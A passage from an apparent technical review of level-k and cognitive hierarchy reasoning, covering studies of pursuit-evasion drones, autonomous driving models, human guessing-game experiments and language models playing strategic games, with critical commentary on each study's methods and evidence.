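Level 3, the best response to level 2, did best in both rows. But with 1,500 games the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so levels 3 to 6 are indistinguishable. Overestimating the opponent makes almost no difference in this game, and even the worst choice does only 6 points worse than the best, compared with more than 50 in the drone game. One likely reason is that Guan and colleagues calculated the best action for every state, whereas the drones learned from experience and often couldn't see the evader.

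The likelihoods were less reliable at higher levels. In one sample game, a level-3 evader identified a level-2 pursuer with some confidence. In another, a level-2 pursuer had trouble identifying a level-3 evader, because neighbouring high levels choose the same action in many states. Guan and colleagues note that this also means a wrong guess does little harm. They don't report how often players who estimate their opponent's level win.

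The 2025 drone study did measure this. Kalanther and colleagues trained a classifier, a network that takes everything the pursuers have seen and outputs the evader's level. The pursuers began each game with one team policy and switched whenever the classifier changed its answer:

| Starting policy trained against | Actual evader | Wins without switching | Wins with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level 0 | 80% | 80% |
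| Level 0 | Level 1 | 3% | 28% |
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 60% | 45% |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 10% | 18% |

Switching policies raised the average win rate from 38 to 43 percent, but pursuers who knew the level from the start would have averaged 70 percent. The classifier was right 98 percent of the time in training but took a while to find the right level in test games. Switching policies mid-game produced histories unlike any in its training data, where policies never changed during a game.

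An estimate can also go wrong because many moves reveal nothing. Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, deal with this in a controller that distinguishes cautious level-1 drivers from aggressive level-2 drivers. When two cars are far apart, both types of driver do the same thing, so the controller learns only from situations in which they would act differently. After each such move, it updates the probability p that the other driver is aggressive:

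p ← (1 − β) p + β if the move fits the aggressive type

p ← (1 − β) p if it fits the cautious type

The controller treats the other driver as aggressive once p reaches 0.5. With β = 0.2 and a starting value of 0.2, this takes three aggressive moves. A larger β would speed up the change but make the controller more likely to overreact to a single odd move.

### Planning for several possible levels

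Even a correct estimate can lead to a bad choice if the player considers only the most likely level. Suppose a pursuer believes that the evader is at level 0 with probability 0.6 and at level 1 with probability 0.4. Policy A catches a level-0 evader 80 percent of the time and a level-1 evader 10 percent. Policy B catches a level-0 evader 60 percent of the time and a level-1 evader 70 percent. Policy A does better against the more likely level, but its overall chance of a catch is 52 percent, compared with 64 percent for policy B.

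A planner can avoid this mistake by weighing all the levels. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving controller that updates the probability of every level after each move. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those probabilities, subject to a limit on the chance of entering an unsafe state.

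Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023) extended this kind of planning to games in which players see only part of the state (*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*). For a driving game on a grid, they trained five policies with the synchronous level-below method from the Hanabi study, starting from a random driver. In the tests, the other cars used one of the four lowest policies, chosen with equal probability. The planner's library also contained the fifth, so the planner had a trained response to each possible opponent.

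Before each move, the planner imagines many continuations of the game:

1. It draws a possible state, opponent policy and opponent history from its current beliefs.
2. It picks one of its own saved policies to guide the search, favouring those that scored well against that opponent in 1,000 earlier test games.
3. It simulates the game from there, trying the guiding policy's preferred actions more often but still exploring others.
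4. It repeats this until time runs out, makes the move it tried most often, and updates its beliefs after seeing what happens.

The saved policies only guide the search, so the planner can choose actions that none of them would. Schwartz and colleagues prove that with enough search, the planner approaches the highest return possible against the assumed set of opponents. They also tested it in a pursuit game with five levels for each role and in a cooperative hunting game with policies trained by self-play. With the same planning time, it beat two versions of an earlier planner in every game. In two of the test settings, it matched a player who knew the opponent's policy and used the best saved response to it. However, the longest searches took 20 seconds per move.

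### Learning from reward when to switch

A player can also learn which saved policy to use without estimating the opponent's level. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) trained drivers at levels 1 to 3 to merge onto a motorway or let others merge. It then trained a switching driver whose only actions were to choose level 1, 2 or 3 for the next half-second. The other cars in the switching driver's training games each had a randomly chosen level from 0 to 3.

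They tested each driver in 1,050 simulated games with 4 to 28 cars. These are the percentages that ended in a collision:

| Other cars | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Switching driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level below | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | – |
| Same kind of driver | 20.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Mixed levels 0 to 3 | 37.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

In mixed traffic, the switching driver had about 16 collisions, compared with about 41 for the best fixed level. It chooses a policy using only the current positions and speeds, so it can't infer other drivers' levels from their past behavior. It must have learned which policy is safest in each situation. However, it was the only driver trained in mixed traffic. A driver trained there to control its own speed directly might have done as well, but Köprülü and Yıldız did not train one.

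Kalanther and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, using a larger version of the drone game and the library of nine pursuer policies described earlier. The game takes place on a 25 by 25 grid and lasts at most 100 steps. One pursuer flies above the buildings and sees a wide area but can't catch the evader. The other flies at the evader's height and can catch it, but sees only what is ahead. The pursuers share what they see, but some obstacles hide the evader from one or both of them. Only the evader knows its destination.

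The evader's level, from 0 to 8, is hidden and stays the same throughout a game. The pursuers earn 1 for a catch and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so the score depends on how quickly they catch the evader as well as how often.

The specialized pursuers' 32 percent advantage showed that the choice of policy mattered in this game. The policies also behaved differently in the same situations. The total variation distance between them averaged 0.55, on a scale where 0 means identical action probabilities and 1 means no actions in common.

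Kalanther and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a policy at every step:

- The offline classifier learned to recognise levels from games in which both sides kept one policy throughout. The pursuers then used the policy trained against the level it named.
- The on-policy classifier worked in the same way but learned from games in which its own answers determined the pursuers' policy.
- The reward-trained selector used PPO to learn which of the nine policies to choose. Nobody told it the evader's level, even in training.

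The reward-trained selector scored 11.2 percent more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8 percent more than the offline one. The on-policy classifier therefore beat the offline one by about 8 percent, roughly two fifths of the selector's lead over the offline classifier. The on-policy classifier's accuracy generally rose during a game, while the offline classifier's began to fall after about five steps.

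This suggests that the offline classifier had the same problem as the 2025 classifier, though it may also have had less data. Kalanther and colleagues report a budget of 40 million steps for every method, but the offline records they describe total only about 4 million. They also don't say how many times they repeated the training, so chance may account for part of the 11.2 percent.

The selector often chose a policy other than the one trained against the actual evader. Late in the game, it chose the matched policy no more often than a random choice among the nine policies would.

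### Revealing the level late

To find out why the matched policy lost its advantage, Kalanther and colleagues built a delayed oracle. For the first d steps, a classifier chooses the policies as usual. At step d, the program reveals the evader's true level, and the pursuers use the matched policy for the rest of the game. With d = 0, they use it from the start.

The score fell rapidly as d increased. With long delays, the oracle scored less than the reward-trained selector, even though only the oracle knew the evader's exact level. Kalanther and colleagues conclude that the matched policy is a good response from the start of a game but not necessarily from a position created by other policies. A best response can take any action in situations its training never reaches. For instance, a policy that always guards the eastern exit from the first move may never have practised crossing the map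 to get there.

The test is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Delay would lower the score even if the matched policy were perfect from every position, because the pursuers use worse policies for the first d steps and the evader may already have slipped past them. If d is as long as the game, the oracle is just the classifier, which the selector had already beaten. A fairer test would stop many games at step d and continue each one twice from the same position, once with the matched policy and once with the selector, so that lost time could not explain a better result for the selector.

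The selector's choices do support their conclusion, because it learned purely from reward and would probably have chosen the matched policy more often if that policy had been best in late positions. A designer who wants to use the matched policies this way could train them from positions that other policies have created, to give them practice in taking over.

### Training one policy against every level

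The remaining remedy is to train a policy with all the levels and to treat that policy, rather than the library of levels, as the goal. In Hanabi, an extra agent trained this way scored higher with every kind of partner than the top-level agent did.

*Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) used all-levels training as a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly varied training conditions. A broken-down car blocks one lane, and the learner must move into the next lane through gaps of about 2 metres. Level 0 is a hand-written driver whose willingness to yield varies at random. Odd levels learn to merge, and even levels learn to keep their lane while others merge. At each level, the other cars in each lane are an equal mixture of the lower levels suited to that lane. For example, the level-3 driver merges into a lane of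 level-0 and level-2 drivers.

They trained five levels, starting each from a copy of the previous level with the same task. Each level took about an hour to train on one processor. They then ran 500 simulations with 50 cars for each combination of driver and traffic. A merge counted as a success if the driver stayed in the new lane for 5 seconds without a crash.

The level-1, level-3 and level-5 drivers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, regardless of the traffic. The level-3 and level-5 drivers did better than the level-1 driver in traffic that included higher levels, even levels they had not encountered in training. The level-5 driver did little better than the level-3 driver, and every trained driver had a collision rate above 2 percent, which is far too high for real roads.

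Bouton and colleagues attribute the improvement over level 1 to the greater variety of drivers in training. But level 3 started from a copy of level 1, so it had also trained for longer. The researchers didn't give a level-1 driver the same extra training, or compare the mixture with training against only the level below, so the benefit of variety remains uncertain. Their drivers have no memory, so they can't adjust to another driver's habits and have to find one way of driving that works with everybody.

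A policy with memory can do both. In the 2026 drone game, Kalanther and colleagues trained such a policy directly against all nine evaders, letting it control the pursuers' movements instead of choosing from the library. It scored about as well as the reward-trained selector, so restricting the selector to nine saved policies had little effect on its score. The selector reached that score with 60 percent fewer training steps.

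This saving doesn't include the steps used to train the library. Kalanther and colleagues consider the comparison fair because both methods need the same set of evaders, and the evaders needed pursuers to train against. That is true of most of the library, but no evader trained against the pursuers at levels 8 and 9, which only the selector needs. Training those two took 40 million steps in total, which equals the direct policy's entire training budget, while the selector saved at most 24 million. The selector therefore requires less training for a designer who already has the library, but not for one starting from nothing, unless it can do without the top two policies.

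### Opponents from outside the ladder

In all these simulations, the main tests used opponents from the same ladder that supplied the player's policies or training partners. In the 2026 drone game, the selector and the direct policy faced the same nine evaders in testing as in training. Their scores measure how well they cope with not knowing which of those evaders they face, but not how well they would do against a new one.

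Schwartz and colleagues tested their planner against opponents that were not in its set of possible opponents. They trained these new opponents by the same method but with a different random seed. The planner still did better than the earlier planners, but its returns in the driving and pursuit games were significantly lower than against familiar opponents. This is a mild test, because the game, the learning algorithm and the training scheme all stay the same. Training the levels from a different level-0 policy would probably produce less familiar opponents.

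A player that estimates levels may also fail to detect that an opponent is unfamiliar. Suppose a pursuer that knows only the evaders that turn left at 80 and 40 percent of forks meets one that always turns right. If the pursuer started with equal probabilities, after five forks it assigns a 99.6 percent probability to level 2, even though a level-2 evader would turn right five times in a row only 8 percent of the time. The estimate compares the known levels with one another, so one level can have a probability close to 1 even when none fits well. A designer could guard against this by also checking how probable the moves are under the best-fitting level, and switching to a more cautious policy when that probability is very low.

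People are the most obvious opponents who don't come from a trained level-k hierarchy. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) estimated the levels of 30 volunteers in a repeated game. In each round, the volunteer and a program both choose 0 or 1, and the volunteer wins if the choices match. A level-0 volunteer copies the program's last choice, expecting the program to repeat it. Each higher level plays the best response to the level below, and the strategies repeat every four levels. The program also learns how likely each volunteer is to change level after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of the 30 volunteers.

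This doesn't mean that the volunteers were reasoning in levels. In every round, two of the four possible levels predict that the volunteer will repeat their last choice and the other two predict a switch, so any choice fits half the levels. The program could win just by learning that someone tends to repeat a choice after winning with it.

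## Comparisons with human behaviour

A game is a good test of whether people reason in levels if each level makes a different choice, which is not true of penny-matching. Economists have run many experiments with such games, most of which last a single round. There is less evidence on trained level-k policies, and it comes mainly from highway driving.

### Guessing games

Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds, with a prize of about $13 in each round. When the target was two thirds of the average, first-round guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium. Almost half the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, the level-1 and level-2 predictions, and few fell between the two. At most 10 percent of guesses were at level 3 or higher.

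Level 2 was also close to the best depth of reasoning. The average target was 24.5, which a level-2 guess misses by 2.3, a level-1 guess by 8.8 and an equilibrium guess by 24.5. Guesses fell in later rounds, but not because people reasoned further. When depth is measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was two steps in every round.

These guesses have another possible explanation. A player might rule out numbers above 66.7, which are never better than 66.7 itself, and assume that the other players' guesses are spread evenly over the remaining numbers. The expected average is then 33.3, and two thirds of that is 22.2, the same as a level-2 guess.

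Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, separated the two explanations by giving each player a different range of allowed guesses and a different target. Suppose one player can guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the partner's guess. The partner can guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times the first player's guess. The first player's possible lines of reasoning then lead to different numbers:

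| Reasoning | Expected guess by the partner | Own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 300 | 390 |
| Level 2 | 420 | 546 |
| Level 3 | 273 | 355 |
| Rule out the partner's dominated guesses | 355 | 462 |
| Equilibrium | 210 | 300 |

Each of 88 people played 16 such games without learning the results. In at least seven games, 43 of them made exactly the guess predicted by one type of reasoning: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, 3 at level 3 and 8 at equilibrium. Chance can't explain this, because each game allowed at least 200 different guesses. The players also had to look up the ranges and targets on a computer, which recorded what they looked at. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used both the guesses and the searches to reliably classify 55 people, 44 of them at levels 1 to 3. This is strong evidence that some people reason in levels, but more than a third of the participants fitted no type reliably.

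### How far people reason

Camerer and colleagues estimated t, the average number of thinking steps, from 24 sets of guessing-game results. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, but ranged from 0 to 4.9. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of company CEOs, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 estimates from other kinds of game, the median was 1.55, and half the values lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The suggested value of 1.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for an unfamiliar game, but a poor one for a group of experts.

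In three of the games, the model failed badly. Many people chose the equilibrium action, which no number of steps reaches from random play.

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared five models on ten published data sets from two-player games. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored it by the probability it gave to the remaining choices. Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, was the most accurate. Players in this model reason in at most two steps and make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff.

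Players' mistakes follow the softmax rule, with a precision λ in place of 1/T. At λ = 0.5, a player chooses an action worth 10 over one worth 8 about 73 percent of the time, and chooses it over one worth 2 about 98 percent of the time. Trained policies that use a softmax rule make the same kind of mistakes.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also re-estimated t for the ordinary cognitive hierarchy and got a value between 0.51 and 0.59, far below 1.5. This would put 55 to 60 percent of people at level 0, compared with 22 percent at t = 1.5. One likely reason is that the model assumes players above level 0 never make mistakes, so anyone who makes one has to be counted as level 0. The low estimate may therefore reflect how often people make mistakes more than how far they reason.

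### One level below or all the lower levels

Camerer and colleagues report that a model with level-below beliefs fits the data about as well as theirs. They prefer all-levels beliefs partly because the level-below model makes implausible predictions in some games, such as a market-entry game.

In this game, many firms choose at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for a share d of them. Staying out pays 0.5. Entering pays 1 if there is room for everyone who enters, and 0 otherwise. Level-0 firms enter half the time, so a level-1 firm enters only if d is above 0.5. With level-below beliefs, a level-2 firm expects every other firm to enter when d is above 0.5 and none to enter when it is below, so it enters only if d is below 0.5. Level 3 behaves like level 1 again. Averaged over the levels, predicted entry changes only at d = 0.5, where it jumps, but in experiments entry rises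 steadily with d.

With all-levels beliefs and t = 1.5, a level-2 firm expects 20 percent of the others to enter when d is below 0.5 and 80 percent when d is above 0.5. It therefore enters when d is between 0.2 and 0.5, or above 0.8. Adding these firms to the lower levels spreads the single jump over several smaller steps, which is closer to what people do. Level-below beliefs fail here because all firms at a given level make the same correction, which is also why level-below training cycles in the three-firm market.

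A more direct test is to ask people what they expect. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had one group play games and another predict their choices. The predictors often expected some players to follow a naive strategy and others to best-respond to it, as all-levels beliefs would imply.

Model comparisons also favour all-levels beliefs. Wright and Leyton-Brown tried many variations on quantal level-k, and the best was a cognitive hierarchy whose players make softmax mistakes. It predicted new choices more accurately than quantal level-k, with fewer parameters. Even Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model is not purely level-below, because its level-2 players can overestimate how often level-1 players make mistakes. Stahl and Wilson interpret this as an allowance for level-0 players.

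However, mistakes seem to matter more than the choice between the two kinds of belief. The cognitive hierarchy without mistakes was not competitive in the same comparison, even though its players consider all the lower levels. A designer who wants policies that resemble people should therefore give them realistic mistakes before adjusting the mixing weights.

The exact matches that Costa-Gomes and Crawford found don't establish whether people expect others to be one level below them or a mixture of lower levels. Of the 35 people who matched a level, 20 were at level 1, where the two beliefs are identical, and the study did not include a type that expects a mixture.

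### Levels of strategy in a repeated game

A trained policy is a plan for a whole game, so experiments on single choices give only indirect evidence of whether it resembles human behaviour. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) looked for levels of reasoning in people's choices of complete strategies.

The game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each earns 25. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50, and the cooperator earns 12. If both cooperate, each earns 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. After every round there is a 75 percent chance of another. In a single round, every player above level 0 defects, so the levels differ only in their plans for the whole game.

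The 394 students played 25 of these repeated games. At the start of each, they chose one of ten strategies, such as "always defect" or "tit-for-tat", which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also said how common they expected each strategy to be. Gill and Rosokha classified a student as level 1 if the student expected roughly equal shares of all ten strategies and chose a good response. A level-2 student expected only strategies that do well against that even mix and chose a good response to them.

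Because beliefs and choices are never exact, the classification needs a margin of error. Gill and Rosokha chose the margin that put the most students in exactly one level, which was about 11 or 12 percent of the payoff. The table gives the percentages of students:

| | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Fits both | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 14.7 | 20.1 | 34.5 | 30.7 |
| Last game | 7.6 | 32.7 | 25.6 | 34.1 |

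Among students who fitted only one level, the chance of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game and 9 points higher for each standard deviation in visual reasoning test scores. Both effects remained when Gill and Rosokha changed the margin. Nagel's players, by contrast, did not take more steps of reasoning with experience.

The stated beliefs were essential for telling levels apart, because players at different levels can choose the same strategy. A student who always defects might expect an even mixture of strategies, or might expect everyone else to defect. The level-2 students adapted to the rewards. In the first game, when the reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 84 percent of them chose "always defect". When it was 48, none chose a strategy that begins with defection.

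Some students classified as level-1 may not have been. In the first game, the largest group of similar answers, from 56 students, centred on exactly 10 percent for each strategy. That could be a level-1 belief, but a student with no idea might write the same thing. The study also did not compare level-below with all-levels beliefs. A student who expected a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players could fall into any of the four columns, depending on the mixture and the margin.

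### Trained drivers and recorded traffic

In Hanabi, scores with Clone Bot measure how well trained level-k policies play with a bot that imitates people, but not whether the policies themselves play like people. Researchers have tested that similarity more directly in traffic, where recordings show what drivers did.

The driver models grew out of work on aviation. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (Yaldiz and Yildiz, 2022) cites a 2014 study by Yildiz, Agogino and Brat that combined game theory with reinforcement learning to predict pilots' behaviour. Later studies applied the approach to unmanned aircraft entering shared airspace and to interactions between cars. The car study, by Li, Oyler and colleagues (2017), was meant for checking the control systems of self-driving cars. Simulating realistic drivers could replace some of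 the millions of miles of road tests that such systems would otherwise need.

Albaba and Yildiz (2020) made the most detailed comparison with recorded drivers. They trained policies at three levels on a simulated five-lane circular road 600 metres long. Each learner drove among up to 125 cars following the policy one level below. It could hold its speed, accelerate or brake gently or hard, or change lanes in either direction. The reward favoured speed and a large gap to the car ahead, and penalised crashes and effort.

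Earlier driver models observed at most five surrounding cars, whereas Albaba and Yildiz's models observed up to nine. They think that this removed blind spots and explains why their drivers crashed less often, which is more realistic. They trained two versions. The binned version sorted each distance into close, nominal or far, and each relative speed into approaching, stable or moving away, which still left about 1.9 billion possible observations. The continuous version received the actual distances and speeds.

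Neither version learned by imitating people. Albaba and Yildiz used recordings of 2,168 drivers on the US-101 highway in the morning to set the bins and the strength of each acceleration. They took nothing from their second set of recordings, which covered 1,835 drivers on I-80 in the late afternoon.

For each recorded driver, the comparison worked like this:

1. Find the situations, or states, that the driver was in at least three times.
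2. Count how often the driver took each action in each of these states.
3. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare these frequencies with the model's probabilities.
4. Count the state as a match unless the test rejects the model at the 5 percent level.

The score is the percentage of tested states that match, averaged over drivers. Albaba and Yildiz compared it with the score of a benchmark that chooses every action with equal probability. They then repeated the analysis using only states with at least five visits:

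| Road and model | Model, 3 or more visits | Random, 3 or more visits | Model, 5 or more visits | Random, 5 or more visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101, continuous | 76.7 | 34.0 | 72.7 | 20.5 |
| US-101, binned | 40.2 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 20.5 |
| I-80, continuous | 71.5 | 14.9 | 64.5 | 6.3 |
| I-80, binned | 46.4 | 14.9 | 41.9 | 6.3 |

For states visited three or more times, the continuous models beat random choice by 42.7 percentage points on US-101 and 56.7 on I-80. The lead is larger on I-80 because random choice scored lower there; the continuous models also matched fewer states than on US-101. The binned models beat random choice by only 6.2 points on US-101. Both types of model use the same levels, so much of the continuous models' success on US-101 depends on how precisely the drivers observe other cars.

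### What counts as a match

A score of 76.7 percent means that the test failed to reject the model in 76.7 percent of states, not that the model predicted that share of the drivers' actions. This happens easily when there is little data. Suppose the model brakes 40 percent of the time in a state, and the driver braked on all three visits to it. The model would produce this result with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, so the test counts a match, even if the driver would always brake there. If the driver had braked on all of five visits, the probability would be 1 percent, and the test would reject the model.

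This explains why the scores fall when the test requires more visits. The random benchmark falls even further on US-101, from 34.0 to 20.5 percent, so the trained models' lead widens. The lead is good evidence that the trained models resemble drivers more than random choice does, but the score depends on how much data there is for each state.

The differences between matched policies also suggest a loose fit. For matched states on US-101, Albaba and Yildiz report an average error of 0.71 for the continuous model. Their formula averages the differences in probability over the actions, but some of their reported errors exceed 1.5, which is possible only if they are sums. If they are sums, the scale runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 2 for no shared actions, and an error of 0.71 means that about 36 percent of the model's probability would have to move to other actions to match the driver's.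 Even a perfect model would show some error, because three visits to a state give only a rough estimate of a driver's habits.

The test has other weaknesses:

- It leaves out states that a driver rarely visited, which probably include many emergencies. A simulator for testing self-driving cars needs to be realistic in exactly those situations.
- It treats visits as independent, although some may come from successive moments of the same manoeuvre.
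- Its result depends on the order in which the actions are listed, and there is no natural order for actions such as braking and changing lanes.
- The published procedure doesn't specify which of the three levels has to match. If any of them could match in each state, the trained models had three chances and the random benchmark had one.

The most serious problem is the choice of model for comparison. Albaba and Yildiz explain that comparisons are difficult because another model would need the same set of actions and would have to give a probability for each. But their own level-0 rule uses those actions, and so would a model that ignores the situation and copies how often drivers take each action overall. Without such comparisons, we can't tell from the results whether training a driver against other levels made it more humanlike, or whether any sensible driving policy would have done as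 well.

### Levels between the whole numbers

Yaldiz and Yildiz argue that three or four policies are too few to describe thousands of drivers. Suppose level 0 turns right with probability 0.8 in some state and level 1 with probability 0.15. A driver who turns right with probability 0.4 in that state fits neither level. Linear interpolation between the two would place that driver at about level 0.6.

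They used a Gaussian process instead of a straight line. This statistical method fits a smooth curve through known points to estimate the values between them. For each state, the known points were the action probabilities of levels 0 to 3, and the curve gave a policy for every level in between. They then used a program to search for the level that best fitted the driver in that state.

With the binned observations, this raised the share of matched states on US-101 from 34.8 to 80.3 percent, above the 72.7 percent that the ordinary levels achieved with continuous observations. But the program used the driver's actions to choose the level, and could choose a different one in every state, so a large improvement was almost certain. Yaldiz and Yildiz acknowledge that the result is not surprising. A stricter test would estimate each driver's level from some states and use it to predict the driver's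 actions in others.

Most of the fitted levels lay between 0 and 1.75, with the largest concentration between 1.1 and 1.5. These values look similar to the laboratory estimates, but the scales differ because they define level 0 differently. A level-0 player in the guessing game picks a number without thinking about anyone else, whereas a level-0 driver on the highway already brakes for the car ahead. Changing the level-0 rule would change the whole scale. Also, a driver whose level varies from state to state isn't reasoning at one level in the usual sense.

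Yaldiz and Yildiz also prove that the best response to a driver who mixes several levels is to play one level above the most common level in the mixture. The proof assumes that a policy earns 1 against the level just below it and 0 against every other level, which few games satisfy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, following this rule means playing scissors against the cognitive hierarchy's mixture of 40 percent rock and 60 percent paper, although paper earns more.

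### Driver models learned from data

An alternative to level-k training is imitation learning, in which a model learns directly from recordings of people. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the main weakness of imitation learning, which is that the model's own small errors can lead it into situations that the recordings of human drivers don't contain.

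A model can predict people's single actions accurately and still not drive realistically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) used held-out data to test models of 47 people's choices in a highway task. In 79 percent of cases, a model that imitated the choices directly gave the highest probability to the action the person took. But when it drove through whole scenarios by itself, its crash rate differed from the people's by about 26 percentage points.

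*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compared eight highway driving models and found that the models learned from data crashed and left the road much more often than those based on rules. Three of the rule-based models also drove more like the recorded drivers.

Level-k training avoids a weakness of imitation because the learner practises in the situations its own actions create and is penalised for crashes. But the designer has to write the reward and the level-0 rule, and people may not share those goals. A fair comparison of the two approaches would require both tests from the 47-person study: predicting choices that the models had not seen, and driving through whole scenarios. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov scores for US-101 and I-80 cover only single actions in situations that human drivers had reached.

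## Experiments with language models as players

A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can play a game if someone describes the rules and asks it for a move. Researchers use the term "level-k" for three practices: prompting a model to think about what its opponents will think, measuring which level its moves fit, and training it against frozen earlier versions of itself. Only the training produces a series of policies at successive levels, and researchers have tried it least.

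### Prompting a model to reason in levels

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Reasoning*, asked GPT-4 to predict each opponent's move in a separate query, and then to choose its own move using those predictions. They call this depth 2, because depth 1 is a plain answer with no predictions. At depth 3, GPT-4 predicts each opponent's move by first predicting what that opponent expects from everyone else. With four opponents, one move takes 5 queries at depth 2 and 21 at depth 3. The method does not change the model's weights.

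In a guessing game with a target of 0.8 times the average, this method won 65 percent of rounds, averaged over opponents that used seven different prompts. GPT-4 won 16 percent when asked directly and 41 percent with the best alternative prompt. In an auction for scarce water, the method survived for an average of 9.0 of the 10 rounds, compared with 7.7 for the best alternative. In a negotiation game, it won 59 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the best alternative. With the method at depth 3, GPT-4's guesses fitted an average of 1.89 steps of reasoning, up from 0.25 without it. Newspaper readers who entered a guessing contest averaged 1.91.

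The improvement at depth 2 may come from giving each prediction its own query rather than from the extra levels. One of the alternative prompts also told GPT-4 to predict its opponents' moves before choosing, but in a single answer, and with that prompt GPT-4 won only 40 percent of rounds in the guessing game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* points out that the negotiation game can't reveal a player's depth. If one player claims three of five cherries, the best reply is to claim the other two, and the best reply to that is to claim three again, so players at levels 0 and 2 make the same claim.

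### Building a ladder around an unchanged model

Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, came closer to a ladder. They used Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, to suggest moves, and built each new level as follows:

1. Draw some strategies from the opponent's lower levels and ask the model for a reply to each.
2. Score the replies in simulated games against further draws.
3. Repeat the scoring many times, and use the share of times each reply comes first as its probability at the new level.

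One version drew opponents only from the previous level, and another drew them equally from all earlier levels. A third kept a library of moves. At each step, it added the model's most common reply to the library and recomputed the equilibrium, as in double oracle.

They tested the three versions on five games. In Eleven-Twenty, players ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus 20 more for asking exactly one less than the opponent. In Tennis Coach, each coach puts four players of different strengths in order, and players in the same position meet. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the prize, worth 16. The other games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto. These are the reported exploitabilities:

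| Game | Previous level only | All earlier levels equally | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eleven-Twenty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis Coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Responding to all earlier levels worked much better than responding to only the last one in Colonel Blotto and Tennis Coach, but made almost no difference in the auction, where only the equilibrium mixture helped. The auction result may be due to the equal-weight version returning its newest level, since Robinson's convergence theorem covers only the average of all levels.

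Responding only to the previous level produced a cycle of three rounds in Colonel Blotto and four in Tennis Coach. The cycle in Tennis Coach arises because the best reply to any order puts each player against the opponent one rank below, except the weakest, who faces the opponent's strongest. This reply wins three matches and loses one, and four such replies in a row bring back the original order. Because of the cycles, in Colonel Blotto this version had the highest payoffs of the three against the unaided model in some rounds and much lower payoffs in others, so its apparent strength depends on when the designer stops.

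The zero exploitability scores for Eleven-Twenty are hard to explain. An exact ladder that starts at 20 goes down by one at each level to 11, then jumps back to 20, so no fixed request is an equilibrium. A version that responds only to the previous level would have to find the right random mixture to reach zero exploitability, yet Kempinski and colleagues report that it settled in two rounds.

The simulations also account for much of the improvement. On its own, Llama most often chose two Colonel Blotto allocations that left two of the three fields empty, which can never win. Scoring the replies removes such mistakes whether or not the model reasons well about its opponent.

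*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the equal-weight idea to strategies written in ordinary language. In each round, the model summarises all the past strategies of each party and then writes a reply to the summaries. Across 13 competitive games and negotiations, the resulting strategies did better than single-round and multi-round alternatives, both on average and against opponents that adapted to exploit them. But a summary can reduce a mixture of strategies to a single vague plan. If an opponent plays rock in half the games and paper in the other half, the best reply to the summary may differ from the best reply to the mixture.

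Language models can also write policies as computer programs. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write programs that solve tasks, such as crossing a maze or driving through a town, and then write harder tasks designed to make those programs fail. Each new program is written for only the newest task, while each new task targets an equilibrium mixture of all the saved programs. Earlier skills were lost when only the latest program was kept, and the mixture prevented this. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model instead of reinforcement learning to compute best responses in PSRO. Adding a level then takes some queries and test games instead of a training run.

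### Which levels the models play

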